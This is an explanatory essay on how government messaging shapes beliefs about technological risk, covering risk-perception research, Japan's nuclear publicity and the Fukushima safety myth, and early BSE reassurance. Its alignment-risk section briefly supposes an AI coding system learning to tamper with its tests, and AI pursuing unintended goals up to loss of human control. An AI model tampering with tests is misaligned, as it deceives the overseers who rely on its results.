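# How government communication about AI shapes public beliefs about its risks

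## How people judge the risks of a technology, and what a government message can change

Government communication about technology is how a state tells its citizens what a new technology does, what good it may bring and how dangerous it is. Governments have used exhibitions, school programmes, official reports and leaders' speeches to communicate about nuclear power, beef, genetically modified (GM) crops and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). Since the 1970s, psychologists and sociologists have studied how people respond to such messages, mostly as part of research on risk perception and risk communication.

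Government-directed communication means messages about a technology that a government writes, commissions, pays for or steers, whoever delivers them. It includes a television feature that a ministry paid for and a lecture tour by scientists the ministry picked, but not a newspaper's own reporting about the ministry.

A regulator that publishes all its test results under its own name, including bad ones, is giving open information. A ministry that signs its message but selects the content to win support is engaging in promotion. Covert propaganda hides from its audience that the government is the source. These mostly fit on a single range, along which two things vary: how selectively the government chooses its facts and how openly it signs them. Even if a covert message is entirely accurate, its audience cannot allow for the government's interest. Reassurance, meaning communication intended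 to lower worry whether or not the evidence warrants it, usually belongs with promotion. Science popularization, a legal duty in China, is organised work to spread scientific knowledge and attitudes among the public, so a single programme can cover much of the range.

Government messages about a technology can change risk perception, trust and calibration, and people often cite a study of one as evidence about another. Risk perception is how likely and how bad people think a harm is, and how much it worries them. Trust is their willingness to rely on a source. Calibration is how closely people's confidence in a claim matches the strength of the evidence for it. If a well-calibrated person gives each of a hundred technologies a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, about ten of them should turn out to be. A campaign that calms people about a dangerous technology lowers perceived risk, may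 well raise trust, and damages calibration. Pollsters can detect changes in worry and trust within weeks, but to judge calibration, researchers also have to work out what the evidence supported at the time, which polls can't show.

Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is whether a source deserves trust. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, sum up fifty years of research by saying that people trust those they see as knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves. These are impressions, so people can trust an unreliable source or fail to trust a reliable one.

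In experiments on such messages, researchers vary the framing by emphasizing the benefits, dangers or another aspect of the same subject. They also look for a source effect, which is a difference in people's beliefs caused by who delivers a message when its content stays the same.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and the number of deaths

In the 1970s, specialists considered nuclear power fairly safe, but much of the public did not. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this disagreement in *Rating the Risks* (1979). They gave a list of 30 activities and technologies to risk experts and to three lay groups: students, members of the League of Women Voters, and members of the Active Club, a service club. Each person rated the least risky item 10 and the others in proportion, so a rating of 200 meant twenty times as risky as that item.

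The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the lay groups did. The experts saw more danger than lay people in surgery, X-rays, swimming and electric power. Slovic and his colleagues compared the ratings with the best estimates of yearly deaths, which they could find for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed the deaths so closely that they seemed to take "risk" to mean only yearly deaths. Lay ratings were only moderately related to the deaths.

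Part of the difference came from how many deaths people imagined a disaster would cause. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over 25 percent expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment of the time, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in the coming year. Disaster plays little part in most of the other items on the list, so the researchers also had people rate every item on nine qualities that might make a risk feel worse. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on all the undesirable ones. People saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreadful and fatal. The researchers could predict the League's and the students' risk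 ratings almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and lethality and their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

Ratings of many of the nine qualities are correlated, and a factor analysis (a statistical method for finding the few dimensions behind many ratings) reduced them to two dimensions, which later researchers call dread and the unknown. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a technical report from 2021, describes dread as the extent to which people fear a hazard and find it uncontrollable, involuntary, unfair and potentially catastrophic. A hazard ranks high on the unknown dimension when people cannot observe it or when its effects are delayed. The same report adds a third dimension, the number of people exposed.

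The scheme has worked well for comparing hazards with one another, but less well for other purposes. *Public health crisis as a stress test* applied the nine measures to American views of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against both, and the measures did not always group into dread and the unknown. People judging a single disease may not use the criteria that distinguish nuclear reactors from bicycles. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) places AI high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, close to nuclear power, but the paper assumes this position and did not measure it.

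A government that responds to public worry with a low death count is therefore addressing risk as experts judge it. Even if the figure is accurate, it may not reduce the worry, which came from a sense that nobody has the technology under control. Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that well-intended policies may fail if regulators do not understand how people think about the hazards they regulate.

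### How trust goes and comes back

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, also argued that trust in a source is easier to destroy than to create. He generalized from a study in which people rated how much various news events about a large nuclear plant in their community would raise or lower their trust. They rated the effect of bad news as much larger than that of good news. He saw conflict over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust, rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality.

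Later tests support a weaker version of the asymmetry principle. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) asked 396 people in Britain similar questions about GM food and again found that negative events had a greater effect on trust than positive ones. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on nuclear power and the food supply, found that people's existing trust mattered as well as the kind of news, so an institution that people already trust can keep that trust despite some bad news.

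Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, tested how good and bad outcomes change trust. Chinese college students chose between a sure ¥10 and a gamble that paid either ¥15 or ¥8. Some believed that an unseen partner would decide the payout and keep the difference, while others believed that a lottery would decide. After a partner's bad choice, students' willingness to gamble fell by 1.32 points on a nine-point scale, and after a good choice it rose by 0.40. With the lottery, the effects of good and bad outcomes did not differ significantly in size. In a second study, students read a description instead of experiencing an outcome, and good and bad information had about equal effects. The groups were small (about 35 students each) and the main difference is exactly at the usual threshold of statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence. If it carried over to governments,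 a failure that people live through would reduce trust more than one they read about.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives a simple reason why even sensible people should lose trust somewhat more easily than they gain it. Someone who trusts an adviser expects the advice to be close to the truth every time, so a single wild miss contradicts that expectation. Someone who distrusts the adviser expects erratic advice, which is sometimes right, so one good recommendation is consistent with their distrust.

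### Amplification and attenuation

Few people experience a technological hazard directly. Most hear about it through a chain of other people, and the danger can seem larger or smaller by the time it reaches them. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes this process with a model borrowed from communications engineering. A signal about a risk passes through "stations", such as the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders and friends. Each station filters the signal, attaches values to it and passes on a new message. The public's response then has further effects, such as new regulation, falling house prices or distrust of related technologies.

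Kasperson and colleagues' main case of amplification is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. The radioactivity it released will probably kill nobody. Yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, led to stricter rules and reduced operation for reactors worldwide, and strengthened opposition to nuclear power. Attenuation is the opposite case, where a large danger draws little concern. Their examples include indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins (strong natural carcinogens) in peanut butter.

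Public agencies are among the stations listed, and one example shows that their influence can begin with the choice of which risks to assess. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical through the air, but it concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was anxious about those. As a result, reporters, politicians and the public heard about cancer from tainted food and water but not about exposure through the air, even though the agency had said nothing false.

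As a theory, the framework is loose. In *The social amplification of risk framework*, a review of three decades of work, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) concede that it is not a theory, and they report the criticism that it can't be tested and can at most describe episodes afterwards. Another old objection is that the word "amplification" assumes experts have a correct figure, which the public then distorts. The 1988 paper denies this outright and holds that there is no "true" risk apart from the social response. That goes too far for anyone who cares about calibration, because public opinion doesn't determine whether a reactor's containment will hold. The useful part of the framework is its list of the points where a message changes. A government can act at nearly all of them by deciding what to measure, what to publish, whom to brief, and what to leave alone.

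### Whether knowledge reassures

Much official communication rests on a simpler idea, that people fear a technology because they lack knowledge and that teaching them will reassure them. Critics named this the deficit model. If it were right, a ministry could reassure people honestly by educating them.

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, most thoroughly tested the idea's starting point, the link between knowing about science and liking it. They collected raw data from 193 nationally representative surveys conducted in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. The surveys contained short quizzes (do lasers work by focusing sound waves?) and questions about attitudes to science in general, nuclear power, genetic medicine, GM food and environmental science. For each pairing of a quiz with an attitude, they used a regression to estimate how attitudes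 differ between people with higher and lower quiz scores who are alike in age, sex and education. They pooled the resulting 499 estimates in a model that allows for similarities between estimates from the same survey or country. Working from raw data also let them avoid a bias common in such reviews, which arises because journals prefer to publish positive results.

The pooled coefficient was 0.08. In words, someone who scores one standard deviation higher on the quiz is, on average, 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable. A link of that size accounts for less than one percent of the differences in attitude between people. It is real in the statistical sense and turns up nearly everywhere, and Allum and colleagues call it "shallow but broad". The subject makes more difference than the country:

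| Knowledge | Attitude towards | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds pooled | All subjects pooled | 0.08 |
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | GM food | about zero |
| General science | Environmental science | slightly negative |

The link for nuclear power did not differ significantly from the link for science in general. For GM food, the link was positive when the quiz covered biology and genetics, so knowledge of the relevant subject matters more than general textbook knowledge.

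In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested the same relationship among 149,014 people in 144 countries. The coefficient for attitudes to science in general was 0.158, close to the earlier 0.14, and the relationship between quiz scores and attitudes was positive everywhere except Morocco. They admit that their three-item quiz was poor. One item asked whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine.

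These findings do not show that teaching people about a technology will make them less worried about it. People who already like science read more about it, so their attitudes may explain their knowledge, or something the surveys did not record, such as family background, may explain both. Even if knowledge gained over years of schooling does make people friendlier to science, a government leaflet on one disputed technology may not have the same effect. Some of the older studies that Allum and colleagues review also suggest that knowledge makes opinions firmer without determining whether they are favourable. In one, on agricultural biotechnology in Britain, the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents were the best informed. Allum and colleagues make no causal claims, and Sturgis and colleagues add that studies that gave people information have found mixed support at best for the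 deficit model.

For AI, the correlation between knowledge and favourable attitudes may even be negative. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in cross-country data and six further studies that people who know less about AI are typically more open to it, because they are more likely to see it as magical. Receptivity is a consumer attitude, not a judgement of danger, and differences in how much people feared AI's impact on humanity did not explain the result. Still, if a government taught its citizens how AI works in the hope of making them keener on it, they might become less keen.

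### Alignment risk

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers and users intend. It is difficult because developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour. For example, a coding system rewarded in training for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Alignment risk is the chance that AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended will cause harm, up to loss of human control.

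AI risk is an awkward subject for any official message. Slovic and his colleagues could look up yearly deaths for most of their 30 hazards, but no such figures exist for loss of control over AI. Experts also disagree widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites for comparison a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given very high figures. AI also keeps changing. Systems good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad arrived more than a decade earlier than forecasters in 2021 expected, and an official summary can go out of date before it is printed.

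Kestin and Soares also offer a small counterexample to the deficit model. In March 2026 Soares, who heads a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, gave a short talk at Harvard and then answered objections from Kestin, a physicist there. Among the 89 people surveyed both before and after, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. It rose by 12 points among those who had heard only a little about the subject. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and Soares was both speaker and co-author, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to how the public at large would respond. Confidence rose most among the people who had known least, by 0.8 on a five-point scale after about an hour. Whether that hour improved their calibration depends on how reliable the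 speaker was, which the survey could not measure. Similarly, if visitors leave a ministry's exhibition feeling calm, whether their calibration has improved depends on how reliable the exhibition was.

### A candid agency and a promotional one

In an invented example, one new technology in ten is dangerous, and an agency examines each one and either calls it "safe" or issues a warning. A candid agency and a promotional agency would both call 95 percent of the safe technologies "safe." The candid agency would also call 10 percent of the dangerous ones "safe," while the promotional agency would do so for 80 percent.

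Suppose a promotional agency and a candid agency each assess the same 1,000 technologies, 100 of them dangerous. Both call 855 of the safe ones "safe" and raise false alarms about the other 45. The promotional agency also calls 80 dangerous ones "safe", so a technology it calls safe has an 80 in 935, or 8.6 percent, chance of being dangerous. The candid agency calls only 10 dangerous ones "safe", so the chance is 10 in 865, or 1.2 percent. The candid agency correctly warns about 90 dangerous technologies, compared with 20 for the promotional agency.

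| Chance of danger (invented figures) | Promotional agency | Candid agency |
|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 10% | 10% |
| After "safe" | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| After a warning | 31% | 67% |

The promotional agency's "safe" gives a careful listener almost no information, lowering her estimate of the danger only from 10 percent to 8.6 percent. If she mistakes this agency for a candid one, she puts the danger at 1.2 percent when her evidence supports 8.6 percent. Of the 935 technologies that the agency calls "safe," she expects about 11 to turn out dangerous, but 80 do. She is overconfident even though she reasoned correctly from what she believed about the source and about 91 percent of the "safe" announcements were true. A listener who makes the opposite mistake, taking the candid agency for a promotional one, stays at 8.6 percent when she could have come down to 1.2 percent, and worries more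 than she needs to. Raising trust in an agency therefore improves calibration only if the agency deserves the trust.

The same figures produce a version of Slovic's asymmetry. Consider a listener who initially thinks the agency is equally likely to be candid or promotional. If it says "safe" and the technology turns out to be dangerous, her belief that it is candid drops from 50 percent to 11. If it says "safe" and the technology does turn out to be safe, her belief doesn't change, because both kinds of agency say "safe" equally often in that case. Her belief rises, to 82 percent, only if the agency gives a warning that proves right. A government that never warns therefore cannot gain this kind of trust, however long the technology goes without a disaster. That may be a long time, as in Japan, where officials gave assurances about nuclear power for decades before the Fukushima accident in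 2011.

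## Nuclear power in Japan: from the Atoms for Peace exhibitions to Fukushima

Japan began its nuclear power programme less than ten years after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, with help from an American publicity campaign. President Dwight Eisenhower launched the campaign, "Atoms for Peace", in a speech at the United Nations in December 1953, promising to spread the benefits of peaceful atomic energy at home and abroad. Less than three months later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout landed on a Japanese tuna boat outside the declared danger zone, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and exposed all 23 fishermen on board to radiation. Contaminated tuna went on sale in Japanese cities. In May 1954 residents of a Tokyo ward started a petition against hydrogen bombs, and by August 1955 more than 30 million people, about a third of the population,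 had signed.

### The agency and the newspaper owner

American officials feared that Japan's communists would benefit from the anger. Three weeks after the test, an adviser to the US National Security Council wrote a memo calling for "a vigorous offensive on the non-war uses of atomic energy" (quoted in Zwigenberg, 2012, *The Coming of a Second Sun*). The officials also had a military motive. The historian Peter Kuznick (2011) cites the minutes of a 1953 meeting at which Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on using atomic weapons. A Defense Department consultant had argued that people would accept the bomb more readily if they also saw atomic energy used constructively.

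In April 1954 officials proposed that the US Information Agency, the government's publicity arm abroad, organise exhibitions on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Its main Japanese partner was Matsutaro Shoriki, a fierce anti-communist who owned the *Yomiuri* newspaper and Nippon Television. Shoriki's aide Hidetoshi Shibata later recalled quoting a proverb about controlling poison with poison to an American contact, and explaining that the good side of nuclear power would smash anti-nuclear feeling.

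A cable from the US Central Intelligence Agency, CIA (1954), contains an abridged memo by Shibata. He wanted John Jay Hopkins, president of the arms maker General Dynamics, to visit Japan with eminent atomic scientists in time to influence the coming general election. He wrote that Shoriki would make his newspaper and television network available for an "enlightenment propaganda program". Hopkins did not arrive until May 1955, but Shoriki had won a seat in parliament that February anyway, and by the end of the year he was the minister responsible for atomic energy.

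Some of the planning was for covert propaganda. In a January 1955 memorandum, the CIA (1955) discussed an offer from an unnamed Japanese political figure to run a travelling campaign through streets, schools and libraries. Japanese artists and printers would rework material from the CIA to "play down or conceal" its origin. The plan was to hide the source because the agency's staff in Japan thought the public was unlikely to accept programmes that the Information Agency sponsored. The memorandum is a request to approve or replace the plan, so it isn't evidence that anyone carried it out.

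The exhibitions were openly American. The US ambassador read out a message from Eisenhower at the Tokyo opening, and the *Yomiuri* had printed a letter of thanks from the Information Agency's director. But the paper's readers did not know that American intelligence officers had been trying to influence its owner, Shoriki. According to the CIA's *PODAM/Japanese Public Opinion Regarding Atomic Energy* (1955), a dispatch from Japan, an officer had persuaded Shoriki to impose a consistent anti-communist line on his media and had then interested him in atomic energy. The dispatch credits Shoriki with turning round Japanese attitudes to atomic energy, but it is dated 18 November 1955, less than three weeks after the Tokyo exhibition opened, and its writer was also claiming credit for colleagues. Shibata's memo suggests that Shoriki's side needed little persuading.

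### Eleven cities

The exhibition ran in Tokyo's Hibiya Park from 1 November to 12 December 1955 and then toured ten other cities until August 1957. Visitors saw a full-size model of a research reactor and displays on electricity, cancer treatment and food preservation. They could also use the "magic hands", mechanical arms for handling radioactive material, to write "peace" and "nuclear energy" with a brush.

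At each stop, the Information Agency worked with at least one newspaper that was popular in the region. Bruno, in *L'exposition sur les usages pacifiques de l'énergie atomique (1955-1957)*, points out that this helped the Americans because Japanese people generally trusted their newspapers, and a newspaper that was co-hosting an exhibition would cover it favourably. The campaign's planners were in effect counting on readers to extend their trust in the newspapers to the message about nuclear energy. The *Yomiuri* promised its readers that even a complete amateur would leave the exhibition a specialist. Prime Minister Ichiro Hatoyama said directly that the exhibition was meant to end Japanese fears of nuclear energy.

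Some of the coverage was critical. The *Yomiuri* printed a warning from the physicist Hideki Yukawa against letting novelty fix people's ideas about atomic energy. While the Tokyo exhibition was still open, a column in the paper complained that the press had almost ignored a fall of radioactive rain in Niigata, which would have been front-page news a year earlier. The columnist wrote that radioactive rain seemed to fall only when leaders wanted to stress the horror of the bomb, and to stop when they wanted to stress peaceful uses.

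The organisers openly put their names to the facts they presented, but they were selective about which facts to include. The official brochure never used the Japanese word for atomic bomb. When the exhibition reached Hiroshima, the philosopher and peace campaigner Ichiro Moritaki asked why it did not explain what would happen to the waste, or what the operators would do if a reactor malfunctioned. A visitor could learn a lot of accurate physics there without learning anything that would help her judge how dangerous a power station was.

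### The atomic bomb museum

People in Hiroshima had already argued about nuclear power once, after an American congressman, Sidney Yates, proposed in January 1955 that a reactor be built there. The mayor, Shinzo Hamai, welcomed the idea and thought it would comfort the souls of the dead. The local branch of the main ban-the-bomb organisation opposed it, chiefly because the reactor might serve military purposes or become a target in a war. Its second objection was radiation. The Eisenhower administration did not back the proposal, and it went no further.

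In December 1954, the Information Agency had considered holding the exhibition in Hiroshima but decided against it because people might associate the display with the bomb. By 1956 it had reversed that decision. The city, the prefecture, the university and the local newspaper sponsored the exhibition. They chose the peace memorial museum, which housed relics of the bombing, because it was the only building large enough.

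To make room, the city took more than two thousand of these objects out of the museum, against the wishes of its director, Shogo Nagaoka. Zwigenberg draws on the papers of Abol Fazl Fotouhi, the American diplomat who ran the local American cultural centre, to describe the uproar. One survivor said that the energy that had destroyed the city was now removing its most sacred relics. Critics most often complained that the city and prefecture should have spent the money on survivors' welfare. The sponsors answered their critics at a public meeting in March, not always tactfully. When a representative of a mothers' organisation raised the danger of radiation, a Professor Fujiwara of Hiroshima University replied that it was absurd to imagine an advanced nation like America knowingly bringing in unprotected fissionable material.

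The exhibition opened on 27 May 1956 and drew about 110,000 people in three weeks, many of them children on school trips (Tanaka and Kuznick, 2011, *Japan, the Atomic Bomb, and the "Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Power"*). That August, atomic bomb survivors founded a national organisation, which supported nuclear energy. Even Moritaki told its first meeting that atomic power should serve human happiness, a statement he later regretted.

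Zwigenberg takes the contrast between the quarrel over Yates's reactor and the reception of the exhibition a year later as good evidence that many opponents really changed their minds. Hiroshima does look like the campaign's most impressive success, but a three-week display is easier to accept than a reactor, and the survivors had political reasons for their endorsement. They were campaigning for compensation and could not risk alienating the conservative politicians who supported nuclear power.

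### The survey at the door

Four days after the Tokyo exhibition closed, the United States Information Agency (1955) telegraphed Washington that it had been an outstanding success. Agency staff estimated that about 350,000 people had come (the *Yomiuri* claimed 370,000). They had polled visitors before and after the tour, which took at least an hour and a half, and found the exhibition particularly effective in "overcoming fear" of further nuclear development and in linking the United States with peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

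| Visitors to the Tokyo exhibition who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| expected to benefit personally from atomic energy in their lifetime | 76% | 87% |
| wanted Japan to go ahead with broad atomic research | 76% | 85% |
| thought the US had made the greatest strides in peaceful uses | 57% | 71% |
| thought the US sincerely wanted to share its atomic know-how | 41% | 53% |

These are sizeable shifts for one afternoon, but the survey can't show much about Japanese opinion. Most of the visitors had chosen to come, and 45 percent of them were students. Three-quarters expected to benefit from atomic energy before they walked in, whereas in a national poll by the *Yomiuri* that summer, only 51 percent of people said they were interested in its peaceful uses. The agency had no comparison group, and it did not contact visitors again, so some of the gain may have vanished within a week. Bruno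 notes that people who have just seen displays of the benefits may be inclined to say yes to a question about benefits. The agency was also assessing its own work, for readers in Washington who had funded it.

Another problem with the claim about fear is that none of the four questions was about it. A person can expect cheap electricity and a cure for cancer from atomic energy and still think it dangerous. The agency did ask about one worry, military use, when it surveyed visitors at six of the exhibitions. The share who were worried about it was one half both before and after the visit, while the share expecting a personal benefit rose from 74 to 85 percent. So the displays seem to have raised visitors' hopes without changing the one fear the agency measured.

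Even taken at face value, the gains were too small to change national opinion much by themselves. More than two million people, about one in 45 nationally, visited the exhibitions, not counting Okayama, where nuclear energy was only one theme of a larger fair. If each visit permanently raised a person's chance of expecting a benefit by 11 percentage points, the national share expecting one would have risen by about a quarter of a point. A larger effect would have had to come through newspapers, television and conversation, which the survey at the door did not measure.

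### What the rest of the country thought

American officials were nonetheless delighted. Kuznick quotes a report that the campaign had almost eliminated "atom hysteria" and that by the beginning of 1956 the Japanese had come to accept peaceful uses of nuclear energy. He also cites an April 1956 survey by the same agency, in which 60 percent of Japanese thought nuclear energy would prove more of a curse than a boon to mankind. Bruno dates the American polls on this question to January and June of that year. *Research on "Nuclear Power and Public Opinion" Reconsidered* (Ikawa, 2014), a study of the agency's polls, reports that the Japanese chose "curse" over "boon" more often than Europeans did.

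Ikawa's project summary in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, adds that people expected to benefit from atomic energy in their own lifetimes but still thought it would do mankind more harm than good. American officials found this contradictory and attributed it to hysteria. Bruno, who cites Ikawa's work on the same polls, reports that only a minority expected to benefit, so the figures should be treated with caution. If the summary is right, though, the telegram's headline question was a poor guide to how people felt about the risk, because people could expect to benefit from atomic energy and still think it harmful overall.

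Kuznick cites a classified report on the campaign that said 70 percent of Japanese equated "atom" with "harmful" in 1956, and only 30 percent did by 1958. He does not name the report or give the wording of the question, which matters because "atom" could bring to mind a bomb, a reactor or a contaminated fish. If the two polls were comparable, a fall of 40 points in two years is very large. It happened while the exhibitions were still touring and the agency was stepping up its other work, but also as memories of the *Lucky Dragon* were fading and Japan was starting up its first reactor, in August 1957. Because there was no similar country without a campaign to compare Japan with, nobody can say how much of the fall the Americans caused.

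### Reasons that did not come from the campaign

Japan had its own reasons for wanting nuclear power. *Atoms for Peace in Japan (2009)* notes that the Americans saw Japan as a promising customer because it used a lot of energy and had few natural resources. Zwigenberg finds that the publicity played on an old fear of being poor in resources, and that some commentators described the atom as a lifeline and a treasure trove, much as people had described Manchuria in the 1930s.

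The political decision also came early. Yasuhiro Nakasone, a conservative politician who had seen the cloud over Hiroshima, believed that without atomic energy Japan would be a fourth-rate nation forever. The lower house passed the first budget for reactor research in early March 1954, before the *Lucky Dragon* had returned to port and twenty months before the Tokyo exhibition. Scientists disagreed about whether to pursue the research. The physicist Yoshitaka Mimura, a survivor of the bombing, wanted to wait until tension between the superpowers had eased. Mitsuo Taketani argued that the victims of atomic warfare had the greatest moral right to do the research, and the country's science council eventually sided with him.

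Newspapers had been distinguishing nuclear power from nuclear weapons for years. Takekawa (2012), in *Drawing A Line Between Peaceful and Military Uses of Nuclear Power*, read the three largest papers from 1945 to 1955 to test the popular view that Shoriki and the Americans had persuaded Japan to accept nuclear power. On 16 August 1945, the day after the emperor announced the surrender, the *Asahi* reported that nuclear power might replace coal, oil and water in generating electricity. Editorials in the *Asahi* and the *Mainichi* later promised a new industrial revolution, and during the American occupation both papers supported nuclear power somewhat more actively than Shoriki's *Yomiuri* did. The *Mainichi* never sponsored an exhibition, and it attacked the campaign as shrewd commercialism following a baptism of radioactive rain.

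This is strong evidence against giving Shoriki most of the credit, but weaker evidence that the press reached its view without government help. Takekawa thinks President Truman's efforts to publicise the benefits of atomic energy influenced the *Asahi*. Between 1945 and 1949, the occupation's censors also restricted reporting of what the bombs had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the public did not see photographs of the destruction in a major magazine until August 1952. For several years, Japanese readers therefore heard freely about the promise of nuclear energy but little about radiation. The 1955 campaign probably worked more by giving organisation, money and glamour to a hope that many influential people already held than by converting a hostile country.

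### The safety myth

Once Japan was building reactors, promotion of nuclear power focused increasingly on safety. According to *Japan Press Weekly*, which has links to the Japanese Communist Party, six representatives of the newspaper association and the nuclear industry's forum toured seven Western countries in 1968. Their leader, from the public broadcaster NHK, returned saying that the public needed to understand how safe atomic energy was and why Japan should develop it quickly. In later decades the state and the power companies spread this message through advertising, visitor centres, textbooks and public meetings, some of them staged.

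The jobs and subsidies that came with a plant helped win over poor rural districts. In Fukushima prefecture, nuclear power directly employed 10,000 people. Officials and companies told these communities without qualification that the plants were safe, instead of saying that an accident was unlikely and that they had prepared for one. Critics later called this claim the safety myth.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco). Reactors melted down, and 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Commissions appointed by the cabinet and by parliament, a private group under a new think tank, and Tepco itself each investigated the accident. *Lessons From Fukushima (2013)* compared their reports and found that they broadly agreed that there had been too little preparation for a severe accident, no real culture of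 safety and weak regulation, though Tepco dissented on some points.

The private commission went furthest in blaming what officials and companies had told the public. *The myth of absolute safety* (Benedict, 2014) explains its reasoning. To overcome the association with the bomb, the industry told people that nuclear power was completely safe, and over time its own managers and regulators came to believe this. A company that then strengthened a plant or held an evacuation drill would be admitting that the plant had not been perfectly safe. Companies feared this would turn the public against them, so they put off upgrades and sometimes concealed faults.

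In 2008, a Tepco study group considered simulations in which a tsunami reached as high as 52 feet. A higher sea wall would have taken about four years to build and cost several billion yen, which the company could afford. One manager observed that if Tepco spoiled the scenery to improve safety, people nearby might start asking questions about the plant. Tepco took no extra measures. The cabinet's commission found that after the 2011 earthquake, the emergency generators started as designed, then stopped when the floodwater reached them. At the oldest reactor, the generators were below ground, following an American design meant to protect them from tornadoes.

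How much the myth contributed to this is debatable. A company can also neglect a sea wall because it is expensive, because the wave seems improbable, or because the regulator does not insist, and the parliamentary commission put great weight on collusion between regulators and the industry. Unlike the other three, it also thought the earthquake itself might have damaged essential equipment at one reactor, in which case a wall would not have been enough. Still, the manager's remark is unusually direct evidence that public reassurance was a factor in a safety decision. Unlike the promotional agency in the earlier worked example, which misled only its listeners, the people who gave the assurances in Japan came to rely on them too, and they decided how high the wall should be.

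An absolute claim is also unusually easy to disprove. A small leak is enough to disprove a company's claim that nothing can go wrong, but it is consistent with a claim that leaks are rare and small. Benedict describes a vicious circle in which people protest after an incident, the industry responds with even stronger assurances and more concealment, and people feel betrayed when the next problem comes out. British ministers lost public trust in the 1990s after giving similar assurances about beef.

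### Trust after 2011

How the investigations began shows how far distrust had spread among people who knew the system well. Opposition parties would not rely on an inquiry appointed by the prime minister. The Liberal Democrats, who had governed while Japan built all its reactors, feared that it would blame them. Parliament therefore set up a commission entirely of outside experts, its first in 66 years. The journalist Yoichi Funabashi started the private inquiry because he thought neither the government nor parliament had ever investigated such a matter properly or told the public the truth about one. He chose not to work with a university because power companies gave universities so much money.

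To make its in-house report more credible, Tepco appointed a panel of outside experts to check it. The panel's chairman, Genki Yagawa, admitted that he had attended none of the hundreds of interviews, but said he had talked to the company's representatives and they were "not the kind of people who lie". The report blamed the size of the tsunami. After a public outcry, Tepco withdrew much of its account of who was responsible, and in late 2012 and early 2013 it accepted the other inquiries' findings of negligence. Nevertheless, by May 2013 a new Liberal Democratic government seemed set on returning to nuclear power, promising better safety standards.

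Public opinion before the Fukushima accident was less settled than the long calm suggested. Protests against nuclear power had continued since the 1950s, and a 1999 accident at a nuclear facility in Tokai, the village where Japan had started its first reactor, led researchers to begin surveying residents. But for a long time, few people outside the industry had studied public opinion on nuclear power. Ikawa found that newspapers in the 1950s and 1960s rarely polled their readers about peaceful nuclear power because they took its merits for granted. When regular research began in the 1970s, it came from power companies and their think tanks, and academics paid it little attention. After Fukushima, Shibuya, one of the researchers in Tokai, concluded in *The Post-Earthquake Disaster Change of Public Opinion on Nuclear Power and Local Communities* that scholars needed to rethink their whole approach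 to nuclear risk, including how they had studied public opinion about it.

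## British beef and BSE: official reassurance and its collapse

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease of cattle caused by a misfolded protein called a prion. British farmers unknowingly spread it by feeding their herds meat-and-bone meal, a supplement that contained the remains of other cattle. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom, and the country slaughtered more than four million cattle to contain the outbreak. Until 20 March 1996, ministers and their medical advisers told the public that beef was safe to eat.

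### What officials knew and what they told the public

Government vets recognised BSE as a new disease in November 1986. The next month Raymond Bradley, the head of pathology at their laboratory, wrote in a confidential memo that if BSE turned out to be a cattle form of scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, it could have severe repercussions for exports and possibly for humans. The laboratory restricted information about the disease during the first half of 1987, and no scientific description appeared until that October. In a Commons debate (Hansard, 2001), the Labour agriculture minister Nick Brown said ministers had known of civil servants' concerns about human health since 24 February 1988 but had not shared them with the public. Brown was attacking the record of the Conservatives, who had been in power at the time, though he said he was keeping to the official inquiry's findings.

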